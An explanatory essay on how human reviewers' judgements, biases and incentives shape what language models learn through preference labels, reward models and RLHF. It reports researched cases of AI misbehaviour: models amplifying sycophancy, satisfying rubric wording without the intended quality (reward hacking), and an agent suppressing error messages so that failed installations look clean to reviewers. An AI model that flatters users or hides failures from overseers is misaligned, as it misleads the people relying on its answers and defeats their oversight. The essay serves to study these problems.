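# Human review in AI training: how reviewers' incentives and the quality of their feedback shape what a model learns

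## How human judgements become training signals

In human review, people compare, score, correct or approve a language model's answers, and developers train the model on those judgements. These reviewers are also called annotators, raters or labellers. A base model, which has been trained on huge amounts of text, can only continue a passage plausibly. Review is a large part of how developers turn it into a model that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. But the model learns what its reviewers reward, which can differ from what its developers want.

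Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that sound travels faster through air than through water because air is thinner, and asks for two sentences saying so for a daughter's science poster. Sound actually travels more than four times as fast in water. The model drafts two answers, and a reviewer has to pick one. Answer A gives the parent the two sentences, mistake included. Answer B explains the mistake and offers two corrected sentences. Answer B is better, but the well-meaning reviewer picks A. It does exactly what the parent asked, it is shorter, and a reviewer who half-remembers school physics may well believe it.

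The dataset records the request, the two answers and the reviewer's choice of A. This record is called a preference label. It omits the reviewer's reason, so it is the same whether the reviewer chose A for its brevity or because they believed its false physics.

### From a click to a score

One label says very little. Developers gather tens of thousands and train a second model on them, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the chance that a reviewer prefers A is

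P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding the same constant to every score does not change any prediction, as Nathan Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on the subject.

The formula also gives the score gap for a known split among reviewers. If 60 reviewers in 100 choose A and 40 choose B, the gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An even split gives a gap of 0, a 73/27 split gives about 1, and a 90/10 split gives about 2.2. Training finds the gap by minimising the total penalty across all labels, where each label's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the reviewer's choice. At a gap of 0.41, the penalty is 0.51 for a label favouring A and 0.92 for one favouring B. With 60 labels for A and 40 for B, moving the gap in either direction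 raises the total.

In practice hardly anyone collects 100 labels on one pair. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it paid for only one judgement on most comparisons (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The reward model therefore has to learn the 60/40 lean from many different pairs that are alike in some respect, such as pairs where one answer agrees with the user and the other objects. Its scores can then reflect a lean that no single label reveals.

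The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proper. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 of these rounds on about 31,000 requests. They subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the model drifted from its starting point, because too much optimization against a reward model produces answers that score well without being good. No person labels anything at this stage. The 40 reviewers who preferred the correction affect it only by having made the gap in scores smaller, and training can magnify even a small gap.

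### Other routes into the model

In supervised refinement, reviewers write an answer themselves, or correct or approve a draft, and the model learns to imitate the result word by word. InstructGPT's training began this way, on about 13,000 requests, before it used any comparisons between answers. If a reviewer writes a mistaken belief into an answer, the model learns to copy the mistake, with no competing answer beside it.

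Reviewers can also score answers, typically from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Lambert reports in *Preference Data* that developers more often train on relative judgements, and that they can turn scores into these by pairing a top-rated answer with a lower-rated one. Some interfaces let a reviewer say that A is far better or only slightly better, but developers commonly record just that A won, which discards the strength of the preference. The winning answer may also be wrong, since it only has to beat the answers it was compared with. Ranking several answers at once makes the labels cheaper. InstructGPT's reviewers ranked between 4 and 9 answers per request, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

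Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are also reviewers, though they are unpaid and unscreened. In the poster example, the user is the person who holds the mistaken belief. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward signal from such clicks, and acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Some developers have wondered whether the person who writes a request should be allowed to judge the answers, and Lambert lists this as an open question.

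The rubric is the newest of these routes. It is a written list of criteria that an AI grader applies to each answer in place of a human judge. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric has hard rules, such as listing exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and softer principles, such as using engaging language. The answer's total score across these criteria becomes its reward.

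A rubric for the poster might award one point each for using exactly two sentences, for suiting a child and for giving a reason. Answer A would get all 3 points, and Answer B would get 2 because its correction makes it longer than two sentences. B would win by 5 to 3 if the person writing the rubric had thought to add a fourth criterion, worth three points, for correcting any false statement in the request.

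### Noise, bias and agreement

Reviewers make errors, and it matters a great deal whether those errors are random (noise) or lean consistently in one direction (bias).

Suppose that 60 reviewers in 100 would, on careful reflection, prefer the answer that corrects the user to a more obliging one. If every reviewer hits the wrong button 10% of the time, the split shrinks to 58/42 and the score gap from 0.41 to 0.32, but the correcting answer still wins, and collecting more labels makes this clearer. Suppose instead that nobody hits the wrong button, but one in three of the people who would prefer the correction gives in to the obliging answer. This moves 20 votes to the obliging answer, so the split becomes 40/60 and the score gap is 0.41 in its favour. Collecting more labels then only makes the wrong result more certain.

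Some reviewers have no opinion on what they are asked to judge. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that people often answer because the task demands an answer. If such reviewers choose more or less at random, they add noise, but if they always choose the smoother wording, they add a bias that looks just like a real preference for it.

Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from early debates about replacing reviewers with models, that human labels have high noise and low bias and AI labels the reverse. This seems about right, but the bias in human labels is low only in comparison with AI labels. Lambert also lists sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users who should be corrected), length and formatting habits as biases that preference data can pass on to a model.

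The usual check on labels is inter-rater agreement, how often reviewers give the same label. The raw percentage overstates reliability because some labels would match by chance. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 answers and each approves 90. They both approve 83 answers and both reject 3, so their verdicts match 86% of the time. But two people who each approved 90% at random would match 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa divides the reviewers' agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would give. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it works with any number of reviewers, missing labels and graded scales.

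The correction also makes different tasks easier to compare. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Both rates are better than the 25% expected from random guessing, but the corrected figures are still low, at about 0.17 and 0.28.

None of these statistics can detect a bias that all the reviewers share. For example, two reviewers who always pick the answer that agrees with the user will have a kappa of 1.

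### The InstructGPT labellers

InstructGPT is the best-documented early case of this process at a commercial lab. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and were scored on how closely both matched the researchers' own labels. They also wrote answers to delicate requests, which the researchers marked out of 7, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and 6 out of 7 on the written answers. Successful candidates worked from detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi,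 at 22% each.

These labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, a kappa of roughly 0.45 if ties are ignored and chance agreement is 50%. If every pair of answers were equally hard to judge, two reviewers would agree this often when about 84 in 100 favoured the same answer, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.6. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors. This group took no screening test and supplied no training data, yet its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The screening evidently did not increase agreement, though its main purpose was to find people alert to harmful content.

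The team then checked whether a reward model had merely memorised the habits of particular people. They split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of the labellers they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned something these labellers had in common. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that the wider public shares it. They describe the result as alignment to a specific group of labellers and to the researchers who wrote the instructions.

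### Who reviews now

Forty contractors would be a tiny workforce today. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 run similar businesses. The Turkish news site bianet reports that these companies place a range of workers, including coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists. It says many are between jobs or doing this as a second job, and that their terms vary a lot.

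The work has changed along with the people who do it. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Hadas Gold, CNN, 2026) profiles Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks questions as a patient or doctor would, and when an answer seems misleading or alarmist, she writes a safer one. Mercor's experts grade answers against rubrics they wrote with others in their field. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), the Chinese version of a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a similar project. Katya, a content marketer who had lost her job to ChatGPT, joined several hundred people who invented requests, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then checked the result.

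AI graders have replaced direct human labels to a large extent, but more for some kinds of data than others. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, while an AI label costs less than a cent, and describes AI feedback as the eventual default. Most of the written answers that models learn to imitate now come from other models. Academic work finds that AI preference labels perform comparably to human ones, yet leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert adds that the exact balance of human and AI data in the latest models is unknown.

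*JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision in subjects where no program can check the answer. Experts can write the rubrics, but models increasingly write them too. In *Rubricon* (2026), models generate and refine rubrics for health questions, and another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, uses them to score every answer during training. The final test instead uses rubrics written by human experts as the standard. *JudgmentBench* points out that much research of this kind assumes rubrics generated from reference answers are roughly as informative as those written by experts.

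AI sometimes replaces human judgement unofficially, so labels recorded as "human" do not always come from people. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them using AI to critique the AI, and a company spokeswoman told Mint that it had caught some doing so.

People are still involved, but many now write the rubrics that a machine uses to judge thousands of answers, instead of judging single answers themselves. A mistake that once spoiled one label can now affect every answer the machine scores with that rubric.

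### Four forms of pressure toward compliance

Pressure toward compliance is any tendency of feedback to reward a model for pleasing or obeying whoever judges it when another answer would be better. It takes at least four forms, which have different causes, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Sycophancy in the narrow sense means agreeing with the user's beliefs, as in the poster example. But agreement alone does not prove that reviewers rewarded it. When Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. They suspected that the training data contained too few requests based on false premises, and did not attribute the response to the labellers' preferences.

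A model can also grant requests that it should refuse, even if nobody holds a false belief. During training, OpenAI told its labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, but it reversed this order for the final evaluation. The trained model followed users' instructions in most cases, even when doing so could cause harm, and when told to be as biased as possible it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of equal size. The labellers had done as OpenAI asked, so if their labels caused this behaviour, it came from OpenAI's instructions to them. However, OpenAI did not train a comparison model on labels with the opposite priority, so the model may have become better at following instructions in general, including harmful ones.

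A model can also learn to write for the reviewer's taste, even on topics where the user has no opinion. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that the labellers came to favour hedging and that the reward model learned this preference. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 that their models had an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process, and that testing a model with the same reviewers who trained it cannot reveal whether this has happened.

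Finally, a model trained with rubrics can satisfy their wording without doing what they were meant to reward. The wording may omit something important, or the grader may misapply it. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) treats wrong decisions by the grader as one route to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without the quality the score is supposed to measure. Before training, the researchers tested five candidate graders on 40 medical answers. The best grader's judgements had an average correlation of 0.71 with the reference judgements, where 1 would be perfect. That is decent agreement, but such a grader could still give many answers higher scores than they deserve.

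Reviewers are also under pressure to comply. OpenAI chose its labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Clients can check reviewers by mixing in golden questions, which are tasks with known answers, and auditors may go over the other tasks. Some checking is necessary, because without it clients can't tell careless reviewers from careful ones. But a reviewer who prefers the answer that makes a correction, and expects the auditor to want the instruction followed to the letter, has good reason to choose the more literal answer. A communications specialist whom bianet calls Victoria worked on a project for a leading AI lab where the rubrics kept changing and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. Her colleagues worried openly that a single badly rated task could get them removed.

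## Theory: how training magnifies a reviewer's bias

A slight bias among reviewers can become a strong one in the model they train. If reviewers choose the answer that repeats the parent's false claim about sound over the correction 60% of the time, that answer scores about 0.41 higher. The trained model might then go along with the claim 40% of the time, 60% of the time or almost always, depending on how it behaved before training and how hard the developers push for reward.

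*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives this relationship for an idealised version of RLHF with unlimited labels and perfect optimisation.

### How a small gap in scores grows

RLHF favours answers with high scores and penalises drift from the starting model. Let β be the weight on the score relative to the penalty. For any one request, the model that strikes the best balance gives answer y with probability

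π(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

Here π_base(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, r(y) is the answer's score, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training in this idealised form only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.41 more than every correction. The odds of agreement start at 3 to 7, and training multiplies them by exp(0.41β). At β = 1 that is a factor of 1.5, and the model agrees 39% of the time. With the reviewers' own preference for agreement still at 60 to 40, the model agrees 59% of the time at β = 3 and 96% at β = 10.

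In reality, some agreeing answers score well and others badly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in the agreement rate equals a covariance divided by Z. The covariance is between whether an answer agrees and its weight exp(β r(y)), taken across the starting model's answers. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than the others. If the starting model agrees with the claim only 1% of the time, the same training at β = 1 raises this to just 1.5%, because there are so few agreeing answers to amplify.

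When β is small, the covariance result reduces to a mean-gap condition, under which agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under stronger optimisation, a few exceptional answers can outweigh the average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% are superb and score 4. Corrections then average 0.2. At β = 0.5 the odds of agreement rise by a quarter, as the averages would suggest. At β = 2 they fall to about a twentieth of their starting value, because the superb corrections now dominate. Similarly, a few very highly rated flattering answers can make a model more sycophantic even though corrections score better on average.

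Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N answers and returning the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection. It amplifies whatever is common among the top-scoring answers, and a larger N has much the same effect as a larger β.

### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

The score gap comes from the reviewers' labels, but only some of those labels affect it, because a comparison between two agreeing answers can't show whether reviewers favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues therefore consider mixed pairs, each with one agreeing answer and one correction. They take the logarithm of the odds that reviewers prefer the agreeing answer in each pair, then average these values, weighting each answer by how often the starting model would write it. This average, the mixed-pair bias statistic, equals the gap in average scores if the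 Bradley-Terry formula describes the reviewers perfectly.

The statistic can be negative even when reviewers choose agreement more often than not. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are sensible enough to beat a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% make the mistake worse, perhaps by adding that sound cannot travel through water at all, and win only 1% of the time. Reviewers then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds of winning are about −4.6 for the worse answers and 0.41 for the sensible ones, so the average is −0.09. Gentle training on these labels would make the model agree less.

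The formula never fits real reviewers perfectly, and a bad enough fit can reverse the result. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers where the statistic is +0.32 but the score gap is −0.07. They also prove that the two have the same sign if the statistic is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. For example, if every preference probability lies between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, a statistic above 0.22 guarantees this. A uniform 60/40 lean gives a statistic of 0.41, which is above that threshold.

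This bias is towards whatever the user believes, so it has no fixed political or factual direction. A model can learn to agree with every user even from a dataset with equally many users on each side of a dispute.

### Tests on public reward models

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's previous one. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and guesses that it can. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Public reward models then scored all 128 answers. These reward models were fairly small (0.4 to 7 billion parameters), and their developers had trained them on human comparisons.

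The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar across reward models and slightly higher when the user pushed back with "Are you sure?". Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so these reward models do not favour agreement in general. Some of the measured preference for agreement may also come from style. A model instructed to support the user probably writes in a warmer and more confident tone, and the researchers did not control for sentiment or length.

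They then sorted the prompts by the direction of the tilt and had a different model answer them, with best-of-N selection. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts that tilted toward agreement and fell on the rest. This is unsurprising, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. Still, it suggests that the average gap is a decent guide even under fairly strong selection, where the theory allows exceptions. Separately, a version of Llama 3 trained with RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version before RLHF, though this is only one pair of models.

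These tests support the claim that a reward that favors sycophancy makes a model more sycophantic. They did not measure reviewers' preferences, so the claim that biased labels produce such a reward depends on the mathematical argument.

### A penalty for agreement, and a conjecture about who labels

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting for the gap in scores by penalizing answers that agree with a false claim, just enough that training does not make agreement more common. In the example with a uniform gap of 0.41, the penalty is 0.41, and the model continues to agree 30% of the time. Of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it should keep most of RLHF's other benefits. But the penalty does not reduce the 30% rate the model started with.

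The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement. The researchers suggest an AI grader, a small purpose-built classifier, or a probe that reads the model's internal activations. They expect any of these to struggle with claims that a user only implies and with answers between neutrality and soft endorsement. A model could learn during training to exploit such errors, for instance by endorsing the user in ways the detector misses. The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, so someone also has to work out which claims are false. A developer who could do that reliably might do better to reward correct answers directly. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

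Reviewers may reward agreement with a false claim because they find it kinder or more supportive, even if they know better, or because they believe the claim themselves. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people label replies to their own prompts. A parent who thinks sound is faster in air will probably think the correction is wrong, while a randomly chosen reviewer may not share the misconception.

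This is plausible, and it matters for products that learn from users' clicks, but nobody in this line of work has tested it directly. A proper test would give the same prompts and answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to independent reviewers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which reports a weak and uneven preference for agreement, points out that real users made the choices in some existing datasets and paid workers acting as users made them in others. But these datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions.

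### The same effect without a reward model

Repeated supervised refinement can magnify a bias in the same way. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim in 30 of 100 drafts and corrects it in the other 70. Reviewers approve 60% of the drafts that agree and 40% of those that correct, which leaves 18 that agree and 28 that correct. A model retrained to imitate these 46 drafts agrees 39% of the time. Each round of approvals multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so agreement reaches 49% after the second round and 59% after the third.

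These match the RLHF figures above, with each round adding 1 to β. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proved a general version of this equivalence for models retrained on outputs that users picked from several candidates, as happens with image generators. When users choose from very many candidates, t rounds of retraining are equivalent to RLHF with β = t. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here, so it gives the value as 1/t.) Choosing between only two drafts shifts the model less. With a 60/40 preference for agreement, one round of two-way choices takes the model from 30% to 34%, compared with 39% for one round of approval.

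The example depends on several assumptions:

- The retrained model reproduces the mix of approved drafts exactly.
- Approval depends only on whether a draft agrees with the claim.
- The approval rates stay at 60% and 40%.
- Each round's training data consists only of approved drafts from the latest model.

The last assumption is probably the least realistic, and relaxing it helps a lot. If half of each round's data comes from a fixed set of answers in which 30% agree, agreement rises to 40% and levels off. If the fixed set contains only corrections, agreement disappears. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that mixing in outside data keeps the model within a bounded distance of where it started.

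The approval rates might not stay constant either. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose tastes drift toward whatever the model produces. If this drift moved the approval rates to 65% and 35% by the third round, agreement would reach 64% instead of 59%. In their model, without outside data, one type of output with enough of a head start eventually crowds out all others, and users come to prefer it. With enough outside data, the system settles at the same point wherever it started. They tested this on image generators and a small language model that generated news text. They did not study sycophancy, so how fast reviewers' tastes would drift toward agreement is unknown.

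Careless reviewing can slow or stop the growth in agreement, but it can't push agreement below its starting level. Suppose half the reviewers' decisions are coin flips. The approval rates become 55% for agreeing drafts and 45% for corrections, so the odds grow by a factor of 1.22 per round instead of 1.5. Over three rounds, agreement rises from 30% to 34%, 39% and then 44%. If every decision is a coin flip, it stays at 30%.

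Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same pattern in reinforcement learning with imperfect graders. The outcome depends on how often a grader passes right answers minus how often it passes wrong ones. If the difference is positive, random errors slow learning but do not reverse it, and if it is negative, the model gets steadily worse. When the team trained a small model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted grades, the switch from improving to getting worse came at zero, as predicted. In the retraining example, the difference is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 with careful reviewers. Making half the decisions random shrinks it to −0.1, because random errors weaken a bad signal as well as a good one.

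A bias that reviewers share is more dangerous, and it need not come from their beliefs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stressful working conditions could shift a whole workforce's judgements in the same direction. This is still a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, with much less from people who compare model answers.

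### When reviewers want different things

Reviewers can also differ in how much they care. Suppose 55 of 100 reviewers slightly prefer the answer that leaves the parent's mistake alone, and the other 45 think it would be a serious failure. If each reviewer in the first group gains 1 point from that answer and each in the second loses 10, the total is 55 − 450 = −395. Yet 55 of the 100 labels favour that answer, and the reward model scores it 0.20 higher than the one that corrects the mistake.

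*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when reviewers differ in ways the reward model cannot observe, the model ranks answers by Borda count, a vote-counting method. An answer's Borda count is the share of reviewers who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited labels, with all pairs of answers compared equally often. The paper gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, even though a few users badly need it.

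The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two answers, but it can overrule a majority when there are three or more. Suppose the poster example had a third answer, a full-page correction that everyone thinks is worse than the short one. The 55 reviewers who like the obliging answer best rank the long correction last, and the 45 who dislike the obliging answer rank the obliging answer last. The short correction then gets the highest Borda score, even though most reviewers prefer the obliging answer.

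| Answer | Beats obliging | Beats short correction | Beats long correction | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliging | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Short correction | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Long correction | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The short correction now gets the highest score, although 55% of reviewers still prefer the obliging answer to it. If the third answer had been a clumsy version of the obliging one, the obliging answer's lead would have grown instead. Each reviewer's preference between the original two answers stays the same in both cases.

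This also gives reviewers a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55 pretended to like the short correction least, its count would drop to 45% and their favourite would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known of this weakness in the Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking does match average benefit if the differences between reviewers behave like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. Labels can also reflect how strongly people feel, if those with mild preferences choose less consistently. In the two-answer example, if the 55 mild reviewers chose the obliging answer only 60% of the time while the other 45 always rejected it, it would win 33% of the votes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) makes this point about the Bradley-Terry formula, but adds that the signal becomes unreliable when labels come from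 many different people, each of whom may have judged only one pair. No method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

Developers can find out where reviewers are likely to disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested these on a public Anthropic dataset in which some reviewers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels did so on 52%. The best new version, which judged each answer by the low end of its range, did so on 13%, and its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. So at least some of the pressure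 to grant harmful requests came from combining two sets of instructions into one score.

### When reviewers see only part of the work

A reviewer with the right values can also reward the wrong thing, because they cannot see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software while the reviewer sees only a log. The agent can add a standard instruction that discards error messages, so that if the installation fails, the log doesn't show the error.

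Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure is worth −6, and skipping the installation is worth 0. A reviewer who sees an empty log has to guess whether the installation failed or was skipped. If they think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, they value the empty log at −0.6, much higher than the −5 for a visible failure. Training therefore rewards hiding the error unless the reviewer thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely.

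Suspicious reviewers cause a different problem. In another example, the log shows nothing by default when an installation succeeds. A reviewer who suspects that the agent skipped the installation will give this log a low score, so the agent learns to produce a long and tedious log as proof. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means giving reviewers more accurate information in a way that makes the overall result worse. They call the first problem deceptive inflation, which means making the work look better than it is. They prove that if the behaviour RLHF favours is not the best, it must involve at least one of the two. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the reviewer sees, and that reviewers give unlimited feedback consistent with their beliefs. Real reviewers are less consistent, so if anything the theorem understates the problems with their feedback.

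Knowing exactly what reviewers cannot see, and what they assume about it, helps in some cases. Lang and colleagues simulated four versions of the software examples. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four, while accounting for the reviewer's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback could reveal which the reviewer would have preferred. The method also requires knowing what reviewers believe, which is difficult outside a simulation. The theory describes incentives; later experiments have examined whether language models actually learn to mislead the people who judge them.

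### When the model supplies the choices

The model under training usually writes the answers that reviewers compare. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that this can magnify a bias that no reviewer has. If a model's biased answers are also its best ones, reviewers will choose them for their quality. The labels don't record why reviewers chose an answer, so the reward model may learn to reward the bias as well.

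To test this, the researchers built a model that, when a request contained the words "can you", gave good answers that mentioned "AI" about half the time and poor answers that did not the rest of the time. Another model, GPT-4.1, then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the winner mentioned AI in 41% of the resulting pairs, and only the loser did in 0.1%. People who judged answers under the same rules produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it usually preferred the version without it when two answers were otherwise alike. Yet after RLHF, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

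The effect depends on the link between bias and quality. When the biased answers were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 answers still tripled their share, from 11% to 33%. When biased and unbiased answers were equally good, the share did not rise. Other methods of training the reward model made the bias grow more slowly, but they also made quality improve less.

The same thing could happen with agreement. If a model writes fluent, friendly answers when it agrees with a user and stiff, muddled ones when it corrects them, reviewers who care only about clear writing would train it to agree. This fits the covariance result of Shapira and colleagues, which depends on how the starting model's agreeing answers score compared with its corrections, whatever the reason. But it complicates their view that the bias must come from the learned reward. Hahm and colleagues found that their model's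 quirk grew even under independent reward models that scored answers without the word "AI" higher than otherwise similar answers with it.

Better reviewers alone would not fix this, because the reviewers in this scenario already make no mistakes. Reviewers would also need to see corrections that are as well written as the agreeing answers. It is unclear how often this matters in practice, because Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between bias and quality into their model and leave open whether it arises in ordinary training.

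## Reviewers' pay, effort and motives: models and tests

Well-written corrections only help if reviewers read them, and the company paying for the labels can't see whether they do. A choice made after five minutes of thought looks the same in the dataset as one made in two seconds. Economists call this a hidden-effort problem. Many employers deal with it by inspecting the product, but careful reviewers often disagree about which answer is better, so one surprising label doesn't show that a reviewer was careless. The company can't judge a reviewer's effort from the finished model either, because its training data mixes labels from many people with text from other models.

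*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats human annotation as a principal-agent problem. The company (the principal) sets the terms of pay, and the reviewer (the agent) then decides how hard to work.

### Attention and the bonus

In a simple version of the model, each reviewer has an attention parameter θ between 0 and 1. With probability θ the reviewer reads the pair properly and chooses as a careful person would. Otherwise they flip a coin. If a share p of careful reviewers would choose answer A, this reviewer chooses it with probability

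θp + (1 − θ)/2

If careful reviewers get a golden question right 95% of the time, a reviewer who is attentive 70% of the time and guesses otherwise gets it right with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815. On a pair that splits careful reviewers evenly, the probability is 0.5 however often the reviewer is attentive, so answers to that pair can't be used to measure effort.

The reviewer gets base pay, plus a bonus for scoring well enough on the golden questions. This table gives the chance of earning the bonus under three tests if every golden question is of the 95% kind.

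| Attention | At least 9 of 10 | At least 85 of 100 | At least 850 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 76% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 85% | 67% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 42% | 22% | 0.2% |

Ten questions provide very little information about how attentive a reviewer is, though they do catch someone who clicks entirely at random, who passes only about 1% of the time. If half the reviewers are fully attentive and the other half are attentive 70% of the time, nearly a third of those who pass come from the second group. One in eleven of the fully attentive reviewers also loses the bonus by chance.

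A hundred questions work much better, but the reviewer can now adjust their effort to the test. Someone who drops from full attention to 90% lowers their chance of the bonus by less than 3 percentage points and saves a tenth of the careful reading. With 1,000 questions, they can drop to 85% at almost no risk. A longer test measures attention more precisely, so as the number of questions grows, the reviewer's best choice falls towards the level of attention that matches the pass mark (here, about 78%).

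The company can raise the mark until reviewers give the level of attention it wants. But the mark is then only just below that level, so reviewers who give that much attention will still sometimes fail. Liu and colleagues prove that, under the best such scheme, their failure rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 cuts it about 14-fold. If reviewers kept their effort fixed at a level safely above the mark, the failure rate would fall exponentially, and doubling the number of questions would roughly square it, from 5% to 0.25%, for example. Failures cost the company money because reviewers in the model are assumed to dislike risking their wages, so they want higher pay to accept the risk.

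Paying reviewers in proportion to the share of golden questions they answer correctly works better in theory. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from an overlapping team, shows that the company's loss from not seeing effort then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the best rate any contract can achieve. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 would cut the loss 100-fold. According to the golden-questions paper, however, proportional pay gives the company less definite control over how much effort reviewers choose to make.

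The coin flip is probably the weakest part of this model, because hurried reviewers may instead favour the longer answer, or the one that does as the user asked, which adds bias as well as noise. The model also leaves out time limits, which can make a willing reviewer skim.

### Which questions make good checks

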